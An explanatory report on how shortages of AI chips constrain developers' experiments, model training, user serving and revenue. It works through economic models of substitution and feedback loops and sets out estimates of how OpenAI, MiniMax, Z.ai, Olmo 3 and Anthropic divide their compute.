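# How a shortage of AI chips limits research, users, data and revenue

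## What AI developers use chips for, and why a shortage might spread

An AI chip is a processor designed to do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, need these chips to test research ideas, train new models and run finished models for users. Each company owns or rents a limited number of chips, so a chip that is serving customers is not available for research. Customers' payments help pay for the next batch of chips. A shortage might therefore get worse over time, because a developer with too few chips would do less research, serve fewer customers, earn less, and buy fewer chips the year after.

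The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, on national security grounds. Much of the dispute over whether those restrictions work is about how far a chip shortage spreads.

### What an AI chip does

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with text. Running it takes billions of multiplications and additions for every word, and most of the multiplications can be done at the same time. An AI chip does thousands of them at once, while an ordinary computer processor is more flexible but does only a few things at a time. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, says this parallelism is why AI chips are so much more effective for this work. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google and Amazon design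 their own.

"Compute" is the field's word for the processing capacity of such chips, and also for the number of operations they carry out for a task. Since chips differ, analysts often count in H100 equivalents, after an Nvidia chip in wide use in 2023 and 2024. An H100 does about a thousand trillion operations a second, and a newer chip that does two and a half times as many counts as two and a half H100s. The unit is handy but it leaves out memory. To write each new word, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, so a chip can be fast at arithmetic and still mediocre at answering users. (When Dean estimates how many AI research assistants a company could run, the forecast drops H100 equivalents and counts the speed of the memory instead.)

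### Five uses of one stock

Developing a model starts with experiments. To test whether a change makes training cheaper, a researcher trains one model with the change and one without it, then compares them. The models are usually small because large ones cost too much. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that his team tested its ideas on a model with 1.8 billion weights because it could not afford to run every experiment on one with 7 billion (translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). Experimental compute usually means the computing used for all research runs that do not produce a released model.

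The final training run produces the model itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. A frontier run ties up many chips for a long time. Dean guesses that one large pretraining run in 2024 used 100,000 H100s for four months.

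Running a trained model for any purpose is called inference. The most visible purpose is serving users. The number of chips this takes depends on how long the model runs for each answer. If a model that used to reply in one second now reasons for ten, nobody else can use its processors for those ten seconds.

Developers also use inference to make training data. They have a strong model produce many answers, then grade the answers and train the next model on the good ones. Making this "synthetic data" can be wasteful. Dean supposes that one OpenAI model had to write about sixteen words or word-pieces for every one worth keeping.

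The newest use is running AI systems as research assistants, which write code and analyse results for the developer's own staff. Technically this is also inference, but no customer pays for it. The developer needs chips both to run the assistants and to carry out the experiments they propose.

These uses overlap. In reinforcement learning the model generates attempts and learns from them, so training includes a good deal of inference. Dean adds a sixth, small use, in which cheaper models monitor the output of others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) divides the chips differently, into those used for serving customers, for safeguards, for research that makes models more capable, and for other research, and those that sit idle. A developer can lose the idle chips without giving anything up. Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute each use takes, though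 in September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed making the allocation of compute public, along with other figures.

Developers can largely move chips from one use to another. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different makes of chip at different cloud companies, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Lennart Heim, an information scientist at the research organisation RAND, has wondered whether developers run their experiments at night, when fewer people are using ChatGPT. But a large training run needs its chips closely connected, so ten thousand spare chips scattered over several sites may not help it. Chips with little fast memory are also better suited to training than to serving users.

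### What it means to be short of chips

A developer is compute-constrained if it cannot get more chips at a workable price, so it can give more chips to one use only by taking them from another. Lin described Alibaba's position in roughly this way, saying that meeting delivery requirements already took the vast majority of its compute, whereas American developers put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research.

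Applied to a country, the same definition covers its whole AI ecosystem, meaning all the developers, cloud providers, researchers and customers that draw on its chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, judges that frontier developers probably use less than half of all AI compute. So a country can be short of chips while its best developer has plenty, if that developer gets them first. A developer can also be short of chips in a country that has plenty. Anthropic operates in the country with the most chips, but it warns investors in its 2026 share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and also compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

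Three different troubles go by the name of shortage:

- **The chips may not exist or may not be for sale.** A government ban has this effect, and so does a bottleneck in manufacturing. In April 2025 Dean expected production to depend, for about three years, on how fast factories could make high-speed memory and join it to the processors.
- **The chips may be for sale at a price that makes the intended use unprofitable.**
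- **The price may be ordinary and the buyer may lack the money.**

From outside, a chip shortage is easy to confuse with weak demand for chips, but rental prices help to tell them apart. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a December 2024 interview with Heim and the historian Chris Miller, Miller pointed to reports that renting a GPU cost less in China than in the United States, even though China was supposedly short of them. He suggested that either China was not short of chips or demand was weaker than people assumed; and apart from ByteDance, the big Chinese technology firms had not been raising their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, added that China had less capital for speculative investments. A low average rental price is evidence against a general physical shortage, but the newest chips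 could still be scarce in large, well-connected clusters.

Whether a shortage makes itself worse depends partly on its cause. More revenue solves a lack of money and helps with high prices, but it does little against a ban. If a developer cannot buy chips at any price, losing some revenue barely worsens its shortage.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 100,000 chips. It uses 50,000 to serve users, 35,000 to run experiments, 10,000 to run AI research assistants and 5,000 for its final training run. For simplicity, assume it buys its training data rather than using chips to produce it. It then loses 40,000 chips. The table shows three ways of dividing the loss among these uses.

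| Use | Before | Protect users and final run | Cut everything evenly | Protect research and final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 50,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Experiments | 35,000 | 3,900 | 21,000 | 35,000 |
| AI research assistants | 10,000 | 1,100 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Final training run | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

If the developer protects its users and its final run, those two take 55,000 of the remaining 60,000 chips. Experiments and assistants together fall 89%, from 45,000 chips to 5,000, which the table splits between them in the same proportion as before. If the developer cuts evenly, every use loses 40%, and a final run that would have taken 90 days takes 150, assuming its length varies inversely with the number of chips. If it protects research instead, the chips that serve users fall by 80%.

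When a developer protects some uses from a shortage, the other uses lose a share of their chips equal to the total chips lost divided by the chips those uses had before. Here that is 40,000 out of 45,000, or about 89%. The more chips a developer protects, the larger that share becomes, so a moderate shortage can nearly shut down a company's research without its customers noticing.

### The claimed chain

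The stronger claim is that a chip shortage not only spreads from one use to another but also leads to further shortages later. Heim made this argument in the 2024 interview. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and has fewer insights. It also supports fewer users, perhaps one million instead of ten million. Fewer users supply less data for training and bring in less revenue, so the developer buys fewer chips for the next round of training and starts that round in a worse position.

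Any step in this chain can fail. The step from chips to insights depends on whether insights come from thinking in the shower or from hundreds of systematic experiments. Heim raised this question and leans towards the experiments. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counted how many of a set of known techniques researchers could still have discovered under a cap on compute, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Lin also saw some advantage in having few chips, since a team with few has to fit its algorithms closely to its hardware, while a team with many has little reason to bother. On the other hand, some ideas can only be shown to work at scale, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) observes that modern language models and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, which had abundant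 compute.

The effect of chips on users is easier to calculate, but it changes as models improve. Heim gives the example of a task that once took 500 GPU-hours and now takes 100. A developer that made that gain but lost 40% of its chips could serve three times as many users as before. Whether that makes up for the lost chips depends on its rivals. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold if both sides get the same improvement. The claim that a shortage spreads is therefore about a developer falling behind its rivals, which can happen even while it grows.

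Developers have substitutes for the later links in the chain, such as user data and revenue. Synthetic data can replace some of what users supply, and so can distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Investors can pay for chips before customers do. Heim conceded that Chinese state subsidies could replace some of the missing revenue and called this a challenge to the self-reinforcing loop.

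### One flagship, many production lines

By the spring of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released models close to the best American ones, and many commentators took this as proof that the export controls had failed. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but said this would not show whether the controls had failed.

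The argument rests on a comparison with factories. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent flagship product, but it cannot make many products or make them in volume, and its costs per unit are higher because it spreads its fixed costs over less output. A rival with ten factories can also try new product lines. Heim notes that training one leading model takes only a fraction of a large developer's compute, even in the United States, so a country with far fewer chips can set aside enough for one. The shortage instead limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how many people they can serve at home and abroad.

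Heim expects a shortage to eventually affect the flagship model too. Training used two chips in 2012 and clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. If that growth continues, a single run will at some point need more chips than a constrained country can spare. Weaker chips add to the problem, since Heim estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe rapid growth in both the computing and the memory performance of Nvidia's chips. A buyer stuck with an old generation therefore falls further behind every year, even if it keeps all its chips.

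The factory comparison is in some tension with the chain, because if fewer experiments mean fewer insights, the flagship model should suffer too, and fairly soon. Borrowing could explain why it doesn't. A developer that copies a published idea skips most of the experiments behind it, and one that steals a finished model skips nearly all of them. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. But if borrowing explains the flagship's performance, a Chinese model that equals an American one is very weak evidence about how much the shortage hurts. The number of users served and the number of companies at the frontier would be better evidence.

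The second half of Heim's essay concerns labour. Think of AI systems as virtual employees, each of which needs some chips to run. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could then field about ten times as many, in drug discovery, logistics and AI research itself, and their work would add to its lead over time. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes much the same case with a ratio of nine to one. (The chart in Heim's essay gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, which is nearer six and a half to one.)

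The number of AI employees equals the number of chips, times the share used to run AI employees, divided by the chips each one needs. A tenfold lead in chips therefore gives a tenfold lead in AI employees only if the share and the chips per employee are the same on both sides. If Chinese engineers could run an equally good system on half the chips, the lead would fall to five to one. Ownership also matters. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American developers divided nine units of compute equally, each would have 1.8 units, compared with one unit in a pooled Chinese stock.

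Having more researchers also doesn't guarantee more research output. Dean forecasts that in late 2027 the leading developer will use only about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, which by then would be better than any human, and 35% for experiments. Dean doesn't put the first figure higher because running more AI researchers would leave the company with plenty of labour but too few chips for the experiments.

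## Economic theory: when a loss of chips fades and when it compounds

When a developer has too few chips, how soon extra AI researchers stop being useful depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with an elasticity. They also use elasticities to calculate how much a loss of chips reduces the developer's next purchase of chips.

### Replacing chips with researchers

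An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. If a developer's research has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to compute, losing 1% of its compute reduces its research by about 0.5%. These percentages compound over larger losses, so at a constant elasticity of 0.5, research is proportional to the square root of compute. A developer that keeps a tenth of its compute can therefore still do about 32% as much research as before.

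The elasticity probably isn't constant, though, because the value of a chip depends on what else the developer has. A company with plenty of chips and few ideas would hardly miss some of the chips. To describe this, economists use a second quantity with a confusingly similar name, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research through the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. If compute and labour have equal weights, the formula is:

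research output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Set compute and labour to 1, and research output is also 1. Now cut compute to 0.1 and leave labour alone. If σ is 2, then r is 0.5, which means taking square roots. The square root of 0.1 is 0.316, its average with 1 is 0.658, and squaring that gives 0.433, so research falls to about 43% of its old level. (At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and economists use its limit instead, the square root of compute times labour.)

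This assumes that the researchers are all human, so a cut in chips doesn't reduce their number. Whitfill and Wu count effective labour as human researchers plus the AI researchers that inference compute can run, and a tenfold cut in chips also removes nine-tenths of the AI researchers. The table shows research output after the cut for three kinds of workforce.

| Elasticity of substitution | All labour human | Half human, half AI | All labour AI |
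|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 28% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 17% | 10% |
| Near 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When AIs do all the research, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers makes no difference, because a developer that loses chips also loses researchers and can't use one to replace the other. So the more a developer automates its research, the more labour it gains from a lead in chips and the less its human staff can compensate for a shortage.

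At an elasticity of 2, the developer could restore its old output by employing nearly three times as many human researchers. At 1, it would need ten times as many. At 0.5, hiring could not restore the old output, because even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise output only from 18% to 20% of its old level.

The same limit appears if a developer loses no chips but gains researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, calculates how much faster AI research could go with unlimited labour and fixed compute, also with equal weights. The maximum is twice today's speed at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 32 times at 0.83, and there is no maximum at 1. The difference between 0.83 and 1 therefore matters a great deal in arguments about runaway AI progress, but it hardly matters for a shortage. After a tenfold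 cut in chips with human researchers, output would be 28% of its previous level at 0.83 and 32% at 1.

Developers can learn even less about substitution from a small shortage, so getting through one unharmed is little guide to how a severe one would affect them. If a developer loses 10% of its compute, its research falls by about 5% whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. The difference becomes clear only with larger losses. After a tenfold cut, losing another 1% of compute reduces research by 0.91% at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 0.24% at 2.

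It is also unclear how to measure research compute. Researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the final training run, because some results from small models don't carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. That number is proportional to research compute divided by the compute in the final run. If a developer cuts both tenfold, it can run as many of these experiments as before, though the "frontier" is now its own smaller model. If it keeps the final run the same size, the number falls by at least the same proportion as its chips. If it tries to match a rival whose runs are growing, it can run fewer and fewer of these experiments even if it keeps all its chips. Their estimates of σ for the two versions fall on opposite sides of 1.

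Substitution gets easier with time. Forethought notes that elasticity estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, and cites the economist Chad Jones's suggestion that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. A developer that loses chips overnight still has a research programme designed for the old number. A year later it may have learned to run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop bad ones early. Forethought also warns that most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. A tenfold cut is well outside that range, so the percentages in the table show what the formula implies for a case where nobody has tested it.

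### How a loss gets back to chip purchases

The CES formula calculates this year's research from this year's inputs. The LessWrong post *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the formula can't represent today's discoveries making next year's researchers more productive, although it can be one component of a model that does.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI development as a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each with an elasticity. AI capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data. The pace of new algorithmic improvements depends on human researchers, the capabilities of the AI systems that help them, experimental compute, the inference compute that runs those systems, and how far algorithms have already advanced. More capable AI raises output, which can mean a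 country's GDP or one company's revenue. Output pays for more of all three kinds of compute and brings in more data.

A loop is any path along the arrows that returns to where it began. Its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, one loop runs from capabilities to revenue, then to training compute, and back to capabilities. If each of the three elasticities is 0.8, the loop has a strength of 0.51. If customers barely respond to better models, and the elasticity of revenue is only 0.2, the strength drops to 0.13 even with the other two still at 0.8. The product doesn't depend on the scale used for capabilities, which is useful because nobody knows how to measure them properly. Stretching the scale raises one elasticity and lowers the next by the same factor.

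Cunningham and colleagues want to know when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in human labour or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens when three groups of loops add up to more than one. The table works this out with invented elasticities:

- The elasticity of capabilities is 0.5 with respect to algorithmic efficiency, 0.5 with respect to training compute and 0.1 with respect to data.
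- The elasticity of revenue with respect to capabilities is 0.5.
- The elasticity of new algorithmic improvements is 0.2 with respect to capabilities, 0.3 with respect to experimental compute, 0.1 with respect to inference compute and 0.5 with respect to existing algorithmic efficiency.

| Group of loops | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research: better algorithms give more capable AI, which finds better algorithms | 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 0.2 |
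| Revenue that buys training compute and data | 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) | 0.3 |
| Revenue that buys experimental and inference compute | 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 0.2 |
| Sum | | 0.7 |

The division by (1 − 0.5) appears wherever a loop passes through algorithmic efficiency, because in this example each discovery makes later ones easier. If discoveries made later ones harder, the divisor would be greater than one and the loops would be weaker.

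With a sum of 0.7, this imaginary developer falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Revenue enters two of the three groups, so the sum depends heavily on its elasticity. Doubling that elasticity to 1 would raise the sum to 1.2. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 but a government banned chip sales to the developer, revenue could still bring in data but no compute. The sum would then fall to 0.25, because losing revenue would no longer reduce the developer's chip supply.

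None of these figures is an estimate. Cunningham and colleagues put tentative numbers only on the research loop, and on those numbers it is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Two of them call that calibration "very loose" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a companion note from METR, where they work. The group left the revenue loops for later work, partly because those loops run more slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues had already derived the general condition behind the framework in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their simulation, growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but technological and economic loops reinforce each other in the model, so measuring the research loop alone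 could understate the total effect.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, also affects whether a developer with a frozen stock of chips can escape that limit through AI researchers that keep getting better and cheaper to run. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, the frozen chip stock caps research effort. Progress can then take off only if ideas get easier to find as they accumulate, and in that case human researchers alone could have caused the takeoff. If σ is above 1, AI labour can keep replacing the missing experiments, so escape is at least possible.

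### The chain in reverse

Cunningham and colleagues built their framework to study growth, but the arrows can also carry a loss. Suppose a developer loses 10% of its chips, and one trip round the loop passes on half of any loss. It does less research, serves fewer users and earns less, so it ends up with another 5% fewer chips. The next trip costs it 2.5%, the one after that 1.25%, and the total approaches 20%. (Strictly, each percentage applies to what the developer has left, and the total comes to 19%.)

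If each trip around the loop from chips to revenue and back passes on a fraction m of a loss, the final loss is roughly the first loss divided by (1 − m). If m is 0.5, the loss roughly doubles. If m is 0.8, a 10% loss grows to 41%, somewhat less than the formula's 50% because each further cut applies only to what remains. If m is 1, the developer loses another 10% of what it has left on each trip, and the loss keeps growing.

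This example leaves out time and growth, but real chip stocks grow fast. A developer that loses chips also keeps the algorithms it has already found, though it discovers new ones more slowly and falls behind where it would have been. We should therefore separate a one-time loss from a continuing one. In the first case, a warehouse fire destroys 10% of a developer's chips, and the developer then carries on buying as before. In the second, something makes the developer buy 10% fewer chips than it otherwise would, year after year.

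The table compares them for a developer whose stock would have doubled in its first year. A feedback strength of 0.5 means a 1% larger stock leads to 0.5% larger purchases. The percentages show the gap between the developer's stock and the stock it would have had.

| Feedback strength | Fire: gap after 5 years | Fire: gap in the long run | Lower purchases: gap after 5 years | Lower purchases: gap in the long run |
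|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | closes | 13% | 19% |
| 1 | 10% | stays at 10% | 29% | keeps growing |

With a feedback strength of 0.5, the fire hardly matters after a few years, while the lasting cut in purchases ends at the same 19% as in the example without growth. At a strength of 1, the developer never makes up for the fire but doesn't fall further behind. A single loss widens by itself only above 1, the case that Cunningham and colleagues' condition describes. Any positive strength, however, magnifies a lasting restriction. So a chip shortage can compound without self-sustaining acceleration, provided the restriction stays in place. For the same reason, evidence that the loops sum to less than one doesn't show that export controls are harmless.

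If the elasticities are constant, m for a lasting restriction is also the sum of the three groups. The imaginary developer with a sum of 0.7 would see the direct effect on its capabilities multiplied by about three. But chips and researchers may be complements, in which case the elasticities change as the shortage deepens. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a loss of research reduces revenue, and then chip purchases, by the same proportion. For a small shortage, m is about 0.5 and the multiplier is two. After a tenfold cut, m is 0.91, close to the value of 1 at which losses would compound without limit, and any further loss is multiplied by eleven.

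### Do purchases follow revenue?

Cunningham and colleagues derive their condition by assuming that compute and data accumulate one-for-one with output. If revenue is 10% higher, the developer adds 10% more training compute, experimental compute, inference compute and data. They call the assumption "Solow-like", after the standard growth model in which a country invests a fixed share of its income. The assumption is reasonable for a country over decades but much less so for one company, because developers sign chip contracts years ahead and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, fund most of their spending with investors' money.

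The assumption matters because it scales both revenue groups. If purchases rise by only 0.5% for each 1% rise in revenue, the sum in the invented example falls from 0.7 to 0.45, and the multiplier falls from about 3.3 to 1.8. Purchases could also respond more strongly to revenue. If revenue came in 10% short, investors might conclude that the company is losing and withhold 20% of its funding, which would raise the sum to 1.2.

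The assumption also rules out the choices that developers make in a shortage, because all three kinds of compute move together with revenue, as if every developer cut evenly. A developer that protects its users weakens the revenue loops, and one that protects its research weakens the research loop. A sensible developer would let the loss fall on whichever loop passes on less of it.

The framework may understate the effect of a chip shortage on data. In the framework, data come from economic activity, so a loss of chips reduces data only after it has reduced revenue. But developers that generate synthetic data need chips to do it, so losing chips reduces their data immediately.

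The usual model also assumes that capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so an algorithm twice as good makes up for losing half the chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which a good algorithm works only at a large enough scale. Capability is then training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. A developer with an efficiency of 5 and training compute of 3 would have a capability of 15 in the usual model and 9 in the alternative. There, better algorithms would add nothing until the developer got more chips, and losing 10% of its training compute would reduce its capability by 19%.

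They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large models, but suggest this happened because developers had growing numbers of chips and looked for algorithms that would make good use of them. A developer that expected to stay short of chips would look for methods suited to small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Lin similarly remarked that a team with few chips has to fit its algorithms to its hardware. If they are right, estimates based on past data exaggerate the harm from a long shortage, because the developers in those data weren't trying to cope with one.

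### What happens to prices

When Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to a single company, they assume it can buy more chips "without substantially altering factor prices". That is true of a small developer. But if every developer wants more chips and factories can't make them, prices rise, and developers can buy fewer chips with the same revenue.

This happened in the winter of 2025–26. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026) gives the one-year rental price of an H100 as $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At the higher price a fixed budget rents 28% fewer chips, so a developer's revenue would have had to grow by 38% in those five months to rent the same number. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, links the price rise to soaring demand for Anthropic's models, wider use of open models and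 newly raised capital. Chips available to rent without a long contract had sold out. IntuitionLabs reports that several providers were raising their H100 prices again in October 2026.

Higher prices weaken the loop for a growing developer, since some of its extra revenue goes to the chips' owners. Price changes can also soften a loss. When a large buyer has to cut back, more chips are left for others and the price falls, so it is cheaper for that buyer to recover. And high prices encourage people with low-value uses to give up their chips.

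Prices for AI services adjust too, so a chip shortage can raise revenue. Suppose every developer loses 10% of the chips that serve users, and that customers are reluctant to do without AI, so a 1% rise in price reduces use by only 0.5%. To bring demand down by 10%, developers would have to charge 23% more, and their combined revenue would rise by 11%. A shortage that hits everyone could therefore leave the industry with more money for chips. If only one developer lost 10% of its chips, it couldn't raise its prices that much, because its customers would switch to rivals. A shortage is therefore much more likely to reduce revenue for a developer, or a country, that is shorter of chips than its competitors.

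Germany's loss of Russian gas shows how much substitution and prices can soften the loss of an input. Russia stopped most of its gas deliveries to Germany in 2022. If gas and everything else had been perfect complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, production would have fallen about as much as gas use did. Brookings' *The Power of Substitution* (2023) reports that German gas consumption fell by 20% while GDP grew by 2% in 2022, although GDP shrank slightly in the last quarter of that year and the first quarter of 2023. GDP might have grown faster with the gas, but production came nowhere near falling by 20%. Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) quotes the study's conclusion that elasticities are larger for an economy than for a single firm. A glassworks, for example, may have no replacement for gas, but its customers can buy glass from abroad. The post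 also stresses that the economists who had predicted this outcome advised the government to let energy prices rise.

The customers of a Chinese developer could likewise use another developer's model, and a Chinese cloud company could rent its chips to whoever pays most. An elasticity measured inside one laboratory therefore probably overstates the same shortage's effect on the whole ecosystem. Germany had two advantages, though. Its government found replacement supplies of gas, and a country can live comfortably with 2% annual growth even if its neighbours grow faster. Revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, so a developer that grew by 2% would soon be far behind.

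## Compute budgets: where the chips go and who has them

How much a shortage limits a developer's research depends partly on how much compute that research used before the shortage. Final training runs took a small part of the compute for research and development (R&D), according to estimates for three companies and measurements from one nonprofit project.

### Most research compute goes on something other than the final run

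OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on final training runs. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, made this estimate in 2025 from two separate sets of figures.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI's estimate combines them into $5 billion of R&D.

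Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs from the hardware they used. For the biggest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour (each range spans the 10th to the 90th percentile). The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million. The top of all three gives $1.2 billion, still only a quarter of the R&D total. The guess about the accounts has a small effect on the final runs' share, since one year instead of two would raise it from about 10% to 12%, and three years would lower it to 8%. A more serious weakness is that the documents predate the end of 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

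When two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose their R&D compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about a quarter later. They estimated each model's cost by dividing its number of training operations by the speed that Nvidia's H800 chip achieves in practice, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying the result by a rental price. They put that speed at 15–35% of the chip's peak for pretraining and lower for reinforcement learning.

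The fourth case needs less guesswork, because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the chip-hours that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Developer or project | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | Leaked and partly projected totals |
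| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | The cost of one video model |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | The total omits hardware Z.ai owns |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | The total omits making synthetic data |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain because its video model Hailuo 02 might have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is slightly too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models from the R&D total. The Olmo 3 team also used 4.9 million hours on older AMD chips to make training data. If each of those hours counted as a full H100 hour, the final runs' share would drop to 11%, so the true figure is between 11% and 18%.

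Besides experiments, the remainder includes synthetic data, failed runs, basic research and finished models that the company never released. The final runs' share of operations is somewhat larger than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a crash, and idle chips carry out fewer operations. Morrison and colleagues suggest the opposite, that counting operations would make the final runs look even smaller. For studying a shortage, though, chip-time is a better measure than operations, because nobody else can use a chip that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug.

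The share of compute used for research seems to be growing as training gets more complicated. An earlier Allen Institute project, which concentrated on pretraining, used only about half its compute for development. Olmo 3 had at least six stages to develop instead of one. Development took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, where the final run is huge, but over 91% at every later stage, including reinforcement learning.

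Copying what worked elsewhere probably hasn't freed Chinese developers from most of their own experimentation, though data from three companies with wide error bars can't settle the question. Z.ai divides its compute much as OpenAI did, with about a twenty-third of the budget. MiniMax uses a high share of its compute for final runs, which fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Anthropic's models on a large scale.

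### Small final runs at a company with a million chips

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and chief architect, disclosed this on X in December 2026 and added that people often overestimate the compute, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

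The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Nesov had estimated that training one of the mid-sized Claude models took 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but now guesses 25,000.

At 35% of peak speed, the top of Denain and Wu's range, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 80 million H100-hours, or 37,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run would occupy about 3% of them, or 7% at 15% of peak speed. At 35% of peak speed, Anthropic could do eight such runs in a year with about 6% of its chip-hours.

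Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, but argues that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Both can be true if a developer uses its chips mainly to find better algorithms. These claims are one company's judgement rather than measurements. Anthropic also trains models it has not released. 机器之心 identified three in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026. The compute used to train them counts as experimental unless Anthropic releases them.

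The size of OpenAI's final training runs is a poor guide to its total R&D compute. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

A developer can protect its flagship model in a shortage because the final training run takes only a small part of the research budget. Suppose OpenAI had lost 40% of its compute in 2024 and had protected both its users and its final runs. The $2.7 billion loss would have come out of the $4.5 billion spent on all other research, shrinking it by 60%. By 2025, serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute. If final runs took another 5%, a 40% loss would have cut other research by 89%, as in the worked example of a developer with 100,000 chips. OpenAI's growth in customers had made its research more exposed to a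 shortage, unless it was willing to let customers wait.

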